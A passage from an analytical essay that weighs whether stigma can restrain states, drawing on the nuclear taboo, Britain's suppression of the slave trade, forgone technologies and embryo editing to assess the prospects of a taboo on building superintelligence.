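Vietnam comes close to being the strongest possible case against the realists. The United States lost a long and humiliating war to a country with no nuclear weapons. It had plenty of warheads and targets, including ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed these targets, possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese warheads had played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons.

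Defence secretary Robert McNamara considered nuclear weapons immoral and militarily useless. He often said that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first, and that both agreed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, held a similar view. Both positions contradicted official American policy, which relied on the threat of first use. Lower-level officials avoided the subject. A 1967 memo on ways to speed up the war listed seven measures. The last was to devastate part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, an option the memo's author called "virtually unthinkable."

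In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, which would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen thought these weapons would be more precise than ordinary bombing and expected some interest, but the planners rejected all of them. He concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, regardless of the kind of damage it did or where it exploded.

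Military leaders who ignored the inhibition against using nuclear weapons ran into trouble. When North Vietnamese forces besieged the marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland formed a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours of it still caused an outcry.

Tannenwald thinks President Nixon did not share the taboo against using nuclear weapons but gave way to people who did. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for an overwhelming attack on North Vietnam. It included heavy bombing, the mining of harbours and possibly nuclear strikes on the mountain passes that carried supplies south. Nixon cancelled it after huge demonstrations against the war that October. His chief of staff opposed nuclear use mainly because Nixon might lose the next election over it.

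American leaders had some reason to fear retaliation in Vietnam. They worried that invading the North or using nuclear weapons there would bring China into the war, and that China might be beatable only with more nuclear weapons. At a conference in 1997 McNamara denied that world opinion had anything to do with the decision, though Tannenwald finds this implausible. The memoirs also need to be read with caution, because men who described their motives decades later, when almost everyone condemned nuclear use, had reason to remember themselves as principled. The 1967 memo and the closing of Westmoreland's study are better evidence because they date from the war.

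### Deterrence, usefulness or reputation

Most strategists explain the non-use of nuclear weapons by deterrence, meaning that each side fears the other's retaliation. This explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other's cities. It does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, why Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

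A second explanation is that nuclear weapons were seldom the right tool. That fits 1950, when bombs were scarce, better than 1953 or 1969. In the 1991 war against Iraq, the desert, with its massed troops, buried bunkers and few civilians, suited small nuclear weapons as well as any battlefield could. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless decided in advance not to reply with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas. A realist can say that he had no need to, because American conventional forces were strong enough. Tannenwald accepts this but argues that the United States built such strong conventional forces partly because officials had come to regard nuclear weapons as unusable. The Pentagon also had ordinary reasons to want better conventional weapons, so the Gulf War cannot settle the argument.

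Paul (2009) offers a third explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that all nuclear states have kept to a tradition of non-use because they agree that breaking it would have catastrophic effects on humankind, the environment and the user's reputation. ASPI Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* calls the result "self-deterrence," since a government holds back for fear of damaging its own standing. *Containing the Atom*, a study of the American strategist Paul Nitze, describes policymakers who could threaten nuclear retaliation while raising a high barrier against carrying it out, and who influenced their successors without binding them.

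Nixon's behaviour fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's, because he decided that the uproar would outweigh the advantage. McNamara's private advice fits Tannenwald's account, and the planners' refusal of Cohen's imaginary weapons mostly does too. Those weapons would have done no more harm than conventional bombs, so catastrophic consequences cannot explain the refusal, though fear for America's reputation still might.

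But Nixon's concern for his reputation was a response to stigma. He expected an uproar only because a great many people thought nuclear use was outrageous even if it helped, and that shared judgement is a stigma whether or not he agreed with it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues against sorting the reasons for non-use into "rationalist" and "normative" ones, and Nixon's case shows why, since his calculation depended on other people's norms. Survey experiments on the public have produced mixed results. *Atomic Aversion* reports that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judge it largely by military utility, while Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found that Americans liked nuclear strikes least of six kinds of attack even when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

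The evidence refutes the strong version of the realist claim about the use of nuclear weapons. Generals and presidents thought the bomb offered something its substitutes could not. Officials, including some who wanted to abolish the taboo, described it in private. The stigma took hold in the early 1950s, when American strategy depended on nuclear weapons more than on anything else.

The best realist reply is that a nuclear arsenal is valuable because it deters attack, not because it can win a war against a weaker country. China attacked American troops in 1950, Argentina seized British islands in 1982 and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, though none of the three attackers had nuclear weapons. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) pointed out that the United States had gone to war with Iran twice in about a year and that its nuclear weapons had not made Tehran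 give in. If the realists are right, the taboo forbids a use of nuclear weapons that states could mostly do without and leaves them the deterrence they value.

The reply is too strong for Korea and Vietnam, where experienced officers believed nuclear weapons would have changed the outcome. But it fits the exceptions officials made. Rusk said he would never have taken part in ordering a nuclear first strike, with the possible exception of a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Alexander Haig, who helped plan Duck Hook, thought no American president would use the bomb except in the extreme case of defending Europe. Both men allowed an exception where they thought the most was at stake, as the weak version predicts.

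### What the stigma never reached

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to stop states from building atomic weapons. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect all countries and punish violators. The great powers could not use their Security Council veto to protect violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working.

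The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with governments banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before discussing inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support. Both of the worries that John Mearsheimer says hinder cooperation were present. The Americans feared that the Soviets would cheat, and the Soviets feared a permanent disadvantage, since the Americans would still know how to make a bomb and they would have promised not to learn. Hardly any stigma existed in 1946 to push either side towards agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later.

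Governments settled for a partial ban on nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire them. In effect, the treaty makes it illegitimate for new states to get nuclear weapons but not for the existing nuclear powers to keep theirs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

The nuclear states have mostly treated disarmament as a distant aim. Their arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but the decline is ending. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernizing their forces, and most had deployed new weapons systems during 2025. The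 last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. This left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN News report.

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in spring 2026 to review it and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a dispute over Iran was an important cause. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. The United States and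 Israel both have nuclear weapons. The dispute shows that the stigma on possession is selective, since states with large arsenals can apply it to a country that has none.

Supporters of the 2017 ban treaty want to stigmatize every state that owns nuclear weapons. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Its first review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy," according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. So far the stigma has had little visible effect on nuclear-armed states.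 None has joined the treaty or reduced its arsenal because of it. Campaigners may be laying the groundwork for a stigma that takes decades to work, as the opponents of gas did.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons has survived, but it faces renewed pressure. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war in Iran had increased the risk of nuclear use by a president whose psychology they considered dangerous, and they appealed to Congress and senior officials to restrain him. The stigma constrained Nixon because he feared the outcry, so it would do much less to constrain a president who did not care about outcry.

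### What states got for giving up the bomb

Some states have turned down nuclear weapons or given them up, so states can resist acquiring them. In the 1950s Sweden, Switzerland and Australia assumed that they would eventually acquire nuclear weapons as the latest military technology. Tannenwald treats the disappearance of this assumption as evidence that the stigma changed what governments wanted.

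Sweden had the scientists and the uranium to build a bomb, and its military leaders asked for one. Opposition within the governing Social Democratic party, especially from its women's organization, helped delay a decision until the idea lost support. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without getting a formal security guarantee from the United States in return, which makes its decision hard for realists to explain. They can point out that Swedish planners quietly counted on Western help and that a bomb would have used up money the armed forces wanted for aircraft. Sweden got a formal guarantee when it joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it now relies on an alliance that uses nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

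South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its apartheid government made six bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the public two years later. South Africa received neither a security guarantee nor payment. But Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat the bombs were meant to deter was disappearing. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and his government was preparing to give up power to its former opponents. The bombs had lost most of their value before he gave them up, which fits realism, but the better standing he hoped for depended on other countries' disapproval of new nuclear powers.

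Ukraine made the most explicit bargain. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 long-range warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the ability to launch them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, American money and written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

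States find it harder to accept a stigma on possessing nuclear weapons when they see what happened to states without them. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said in 2026 that influential voices, including some world leaders, were promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, quotes Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, as saying in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to his time as defence minister in the 1990s. He said this a few months after American and Israeli air strikes.

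### From using to building

The nuclear taboo formed after a weapon had destroyed two cities and after more than one state had it. Survivors of the bombings have kept the memory alive. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 and in Hiroshima in 1945, addressed the opening of the ban treaty's review conference in November 2026. Officials also had many occasions to hold back, and each time they did, using the bomb became harder. A taboo on building superintelligence would have to work the first time, because a builder who could dominate everyone else would leave no later crises in which a habit of restraint could develop.

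The taboo on nuclear use also required governments to give up less. The United States could condemn nuclear war, keep thousands of warheads and still deter its enemies. A government that gave up superintelligence would lose all the benefits it hoped to gain, unless weaker AI could supply most of them.

The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the norm against acquiring the bomb. It has worked better than many people expected in the 1960s, since only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But it exempts the first five to build them, and nuclear-armed states have enforced it partly by protecting allies and bombing enemies. A similar rule for superintelligence could stop a sixth country from building it, but exempting the leading countries would let them build it, which is what campaigners most want to prevent.

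Baruch's plan had no such exemption in the end, and it failed. It also faced an obstacle that a ban on superintelligence would not, because it required the United States to give up a weapon it already had and the Soviet Union to stop just short of getting one. Nobody has a superintelligence to give up yet. But governments could still suspect one another of building one in secret, and in 1946 similar suspicion kept the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on whether the ban or the inspections should come first.

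## Can a stigma defeat a practice that makes people rich?

Realists apply their claim to wealth as well as weapons, because they regard economic strength as the basis of military strength. They would not expect a state to give up a profitable practice on moral grounds while its rivals carried on and grew richer. Britain did this when Parliament banned the Atlantic slave trade in 1807. In the years before the ban, British ships carried more than half of all the slaves shipped to the Americas. British governments then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop.

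### What the campaign cost

The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The trade was large and still growing. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, around 1,340 slaving voyages left British ports between 1791 and 1800 and took nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas. In 1805–06, British colonies used slave labour to produce 55 percent of the world's sugar. Sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income.

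Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which recipients can spend wherever they like, averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
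|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

The items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for West African exports, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left it out of the total to avoid counting some goods twice.

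The historian Alan Lester objects to how British campaigners for a naval memorial have used the total cost. They rounded it up to 2 percent and presented it as the cost of the Royal Navy's patrols, which was at most 0.05 percent. Almost all the rest is compensation or income that Britons would have earned by continuing to trade and use slaves. Lester is right about the patrols, but forgone income is the right test of the realists' claim that people won't give up a profitable practice. The estimate is still rough, because it depends on a guess about what British traders and planters would have earned over sixty years and includes the effects of freeing the slaves in Britain's colonies, which Parliament voted to do in 1833.

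The sugar figures are more reliable. In the 35 years after 1807, production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar had dropped to 15 percent by 1850.

Some Britons opposed the slave trade knowing that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Defenders of the trade publicized the likely costs at every stage, while abolitionists were usually too optimistic. Abolitionists wrongly predicted that other countries would follow Britain's example and that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves.

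### Was the trade already in decline?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped Britain industrialize but no longer suited an economy that was moving towards free trade. If he was right, abolition is consistent with realism, because Britain gave up slavery when it was no longer profitable.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Most specialists now agree, and Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis, which holds that slavery was already losing its economic value, discredited. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden as historians who still dissent. He also discusses Joseph Inikori, who defends Williams but stresses that trade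 with the slave-based Atlantic economies was the most dynamic part of English overseas commerce until 1850. That makes it harder to believe that Britain had nothing left to gain from slavery.

In a *History Today* discussion with Walvin and two other historians, Nicholas Radburn describes the system of 1787 as thriving and profitable, but thinks Britain's growing trade with India was already eclipsing it. Kaufmann and Pape report that the West Indian trade was still worth more than all Britain's other trade with its empire at the start of the 1800s. Katie Donington, another contributor to the discussion, points out that profits varied between colonies. Exhausted soil was hurting Jamaica, while British Guiana made a great deal of money until the end.

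Defenders of the slave trade had long argued that merchant ships sailing to the West Indies trained the seamen whom the Royal Navy needed in wartime. Petley (2015) finds that this argument had lost its force by the time Parliament voted to abolish the trade in 1807, partly because of the slave revolution in Haiti and the British victory at Trafalgar in 1805. Slave revolts later reduced the value of plantations, and compensation for abolishing slavery gave owners in the affected colonies a way out of a damaged investment. Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolishing slavery if their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts, an effect that accounts for 37 to 43 votes.

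Self-interest therefore explains some of the votes to free the slaves, but not why Britain gave up a growing slave trade in 1807. The campaign refutes the strong version of the realist claim where wealth is concerned, since Britons came to see the trade as disgraceful while it was making them money.

### How a minority got its way

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but for decades they did nothing about it. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the eventual action to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England and had fewer rights than its members. The Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt system that was endangering the nation's soul, which mattered far more to them than losing money. In 1791–92 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions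 with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men.

The abolitionists had few votes in Parliament. William Wilberforce, who led their cause, could count on about thirty committed members of the House of Commons, whom opponents mocked as "Saints." The planters and slave traders had a similar number. The outcome depended on politicians without strong views, many of whom wanted a safe concession to make to an angry public. The Tories, who were usually in power, could end the slave trade without changing who ruled Britain, whereas extending the vote would have threatened them directly.

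Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll." In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. A party that wanted their support had to accept their programme and settle for the respectability that came with it. Even so, abolition failed repeatedly in the 1790s, when the French Revolution made reform look dangerous. It passed only after Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806 and a coalition dominated by the rival Whig party took office.

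The Dissenters gained much more power in 1832, when a reform act gave many of them the vote. They then made up about 21 percent of the electorate, while the two main parties were between 4 and 16 points apart at the elections from 1835 to 1857, so either party risked defeat if it lost their votes. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the duties that protected British colonial sugar, which would have let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own members abandoned it, and the government fell.

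Five years later Parliament equalized the sugar duties after all. The protection had been costing consumers at least £5 million a year, and this was the only time a mass movement formed against the moral bloc. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. The moral bloc could impose large costs as long as most voters did not organize against them, but it lost when the cost was a higher price for sugar, which is the kind of defeat the weak version predicts.

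Kaufmann and Pape built their theory from one case, chosen because it was the most extreme. They think it is the only clear example of a state sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad. The rarity of such sacrifices also favours the weak version.

### Gunboats and other people's ships

Stigma in Britain did little to stop foreign slavers. Nearly all the other Atlantic powers agreed in principle to end the trade, but they refused to give the Royal Navy effective rights to search their ships, so slavers changed flags. Between 1811 and 1850, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade.

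Britain tried to end other countries' slave trading with treaties and bribes, and then with force. Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845 without their governments' consent. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and that September Brazil gave in and passed a law to suppress the trade. Britain was more cautious with stronger countries. It backed down when the United States resisted searches in 1841, and in 1845 it had to suspend a search agreement with France. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, after a revolution, and the United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

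Historians disagree about how much the navy achieved. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. The historian David Eltis, whom Lester quotes, thinks the patrols did very little and that the trade ended because Brazil and Cuba withdrew from it. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who find that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships but reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil's law of 1850. Much of the disagreement is about whether that law, which Brazil passed under British naval pressure, counts as a British success.

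Realists can put much weight on Britain's naval power in explaining abolition. Trafalgar had secured Britain against invasion and left its navy without a serious rival, so Britain could act on scruples that a weaker state would have had to set aside. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that by 1807 British politicians expected the US Congress to end slave imports and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. Radburn thinks abolition also gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and, later, to colonize Africa. French and American observers suspected this at the time.

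Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain gained almost nothing it could have foreseen. Its new bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had little other use until the 1880s. The campaign also damaged relations with France and pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia, its main rival. Gwee and Tan find that ideology mattered most in parliamentary votes on whether to keep the patrols. But Britain put its own security ahead of the patrols. They occupied about 15 percent of British warships at their peak, and the government cut them back during the Opium War and the Crimean War.

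*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) recounts that by the mid-1840s a growing number of governments condemned slavery as a "crime against humanity." Their treaties allowed them to enforce the ban by military means. The stigma spread because Britain, the strongest naval power, backed it. Britain could also let Brazil and Cuba gain a larger share of the sugar market without endangering itself, because neither could turn that share into power over Britain. A rival that kept pursuing a decisive weapon would be much harder to tolerate.

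### Fortunes nobody collected

The losses from declining to develop a technology are harder to estimate than Britain's losses from giving up a business that already had customers and account books, because nobody has sold the technology yet.

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has collected cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It calls a case a "resisted technological temptation" when concern for distant people, or an ethical objection, outweighed a strong incentive to go ahead. It has investigated three of these: nuclear power, which some countries turned against; geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale changes to the climate; and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly.

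AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and says that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the necessary experiments. It also estimates that challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines would have brought a one-time gain of similar size and saved between 100,000 and a million lives.

These figures measure benefits to everyone, not money that somebody could have earned. A cooler planet is hard to sell because people who don't pay for it get it too. Most of the benefit of geoengineering is also decades away, so little of it has been lost so far. Vaccine makers would have kept only part of the gain from faster trials. AI Impacts blames the failure to run such trials on the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. A board can expect blame if a volunteer dies but not if strangers die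 waiting for a vaccine. Both cases show that people sometimes forgo large benefits, but neither shows a company or government turning down a fortune it could have kept.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of risks and cost.

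Few of these decisions involved stigma. The sawmill investors feared the law, and Maas attributes other delays to bureaucratic rivalry or to earlier investments that drew attention elsewhere. He finds genuine moral concern, public pressure or worry about international standing in only a few cases. The forgone profits are also hard to estimate. OGAS, the proposed Soviet computer network, looks valuable now because the internet made fortunes, but nobody knows whether it would have worked.

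Maas warns against assuming that an abandoned project could never have succeeded, but this doesn't show that any of these projects would have been profitable. He thinks past restraint was easier where a technology needed a long development with no profitable uses along the way, where one institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He judges these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

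### Cloned and edited children

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on to its own children. Like human cloning, it carries a stigma. Scientists who tried either one would risk prosecution and the loss of their careers.

After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. No one has credibly reported a cloned child, but few people wanted one, since infertile couples already had IVF and donor eggs or sperm. The bans removed a small market and left companies in many countries free to profit from cloning livestock and pets.

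The norm against editing embryos is under more pressure. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had altered embryos to make babies resistant to HIV. He went to prison for practising medicine illegally, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Fortune (2025) reports that embryo editing is illegal in 70 countries or banned through funding restrictions. Yet Preventive, a San Francisco startup, has raised $30 million to study it, with backing from Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The Independent cites a report that Preventive was considering tests in the United Arab Emirates, where the practice is legal.

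Investors are therefore willing to bet against the stigma, though $30 million is tiny beside what companies now spend on AI. Editing also has a good substitute, since most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can test several IVF embryos and choose one without it. There might be a much larger market for smarter or taller children, but these traits depend on a great many genes, and nobody has shown how to produce them by editing. By restricting editing, governments have so far given up only speculative income.

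The objection to editing is also partly about danger, which researchers may be able to reduce. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and wants to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, opponents will have to rely on objections that apply even to a safe procedure, which may persuade fewer people.

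### Victims people can see

Opponents of the slave trade could point to people who were already suffering. They published descriptions of the slave ships for decades, and enslaved people drew attention to their cause by rebelling. After an 1831 revolt in Jamaica, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. Opponents of cloning and embryo editing mostly have to describe harm to children who do not exist yet.

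Visible victims were not enough to move Britain, whose people had known for generations how brutal slavery was. Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters accepted such high costs because they believed God punished nations for their sins and feared for their own country. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's wrath against England. The Dissenters mostly feared future punishment, although many believers thought it had already begun with the loss of the American colonies. The campaign thus drew on both sympathy for existing victims and fear of a national disaster.

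People can also stigmatize a practice before it has hurt anyone, as they did with cloning. But in the cases here where all the harm lay in the future, nobody had to give up existing income, so these stigmas did not have to overcome existing profits, as the stigma against the slave trade did. Sympathy for visible victims can also help a new technology. Preventive says it wants to address "devastating genetic conditions," and its supporters can point to families who live with these diseases today, while the children whom editing might harm have not been born.

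## Is superintelligence the hardest case for a taboo?

Opponents of superintelligence have to stigmatize a technology that promises both military dominance and great wealth, and do so before it has hurt anyone. The campaigns against gas, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons each avoided at least one of these difficulties.

| | Poison gas | Blinding lasers | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
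| Military value | Modest for strong armies, greater for weak ones | Low | Very high, mostly as a deterrent | Believers expect more than from any earlier weapon |
| Substitutes | High explosive | Dazzlers and ordinary guns | Conventional forces in most wars; nothing equal as a deterrent | Weaker AI for much of the wealth; nothing for dominance |
| Wealth | Little | Almost none | Little from bombs; states could keep nuclear power | Possibly faster growth than any economy has known |
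| Past victims | About 1.3 million casualties in the First World War | Almost none | Two cities | None |
| Clarity of the line | Clear, apart from tear gas | Narrow but clear | Clear for use: any nuclear explosion in war | No agreed threshold |
| Number of actors | Most industrial states | Eight countries with research programmes | One state in 1945, nine today | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
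| Interests that profit | Gas services and chemical firms | A few small programmes | Armed forces and weapons laboratories | Very large companies, their investors and their governments |

The number of actors is the only factor that clearly favours a taboo on superintelligence. The lack of a clear line may hinder a taboo as much as the size of the strategic advantage does. A chemist can tell whether a shell contains mustard gas, but nobody can say which training run would turn a very capable AI into a superintelligence. The Hoover Institution lists four mutually reinforcing obstacles to regulating AI by treaty: vague definitions, civilian uses, rivalry between states and the difficulty of verification.

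Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow use and needs conspicuous plants, so inspectors can check it without learning much else. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. That would help control how armies use AI, but it would leave companies free to build superintelligence.

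### From automated research to a disarmed rival

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes how superintelligence could bring dominance. Like I. J. Good, Aschenbrenner starts with machines that do research. Once AI surpasses the best human scientists, its owner could run billions of copies day and night. If the owner set them to work on weapons, they might make a century's military progress in less than ten years.

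Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, stealth and guided weapons. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

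Robots would then turn the designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to build more automated factories, until the leader could produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors.

A state that far ahead could still lose its cities to a nuclear-armed enemy, so Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on a way to disarm that enemy. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage warheads, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

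*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrents, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to wreck their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could cancel those deterrents too and decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors, the analogy that divided Katja Grace's readers a decade earlier.

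Submarines show why the speed of technological progress worries strategists. OpenAI asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines and keep them in service for decades. In OpenAI's example, before the last submarine was first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what its planners expected it to face at the end of its service life.

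Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning to dismiss a treaty. He argues that governments would take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only if they believed in its power, and that they would then also see military predominance at stake. Each would fear that the other was about to break out of the agreement. Opponents of gas could call it horrible without making generals want it more, but on this view, convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous also gives that government a reason to build it.

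Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, through cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres, so a state that made a bid for dominance would provoke its rivals into attacking its project. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If it works, states would hold back for fear of sabotage, even if nobody thought superintelligence illegitimate.

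### What a ban would cost in money

Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could plausibly raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year. If superintelligence raised growth to 20 percent a year, a country that gave it up could lose a larger share of its income in one year than Britain lost in a decade.

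Rich countries have always needed workers as well as capital. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with enough advanced chips could run AI agents instead of hiring people, so its wealth and power would depend less on its population and more on how many chips it had. Realists would therefore expect governments to want superintelligence even if it never produced a new weapon.

Companies are already spending on that expectation. Hendrycks and his co-authors reported in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, a roughly five-hundredfold increase over nine years. For comparison, they put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 percent of American GDP. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted training centres that would cost a trillion dollars each and companies worth $10 trillion. Investors who spend this much stand to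 lose a great deal if governments forbid more advanced AI.

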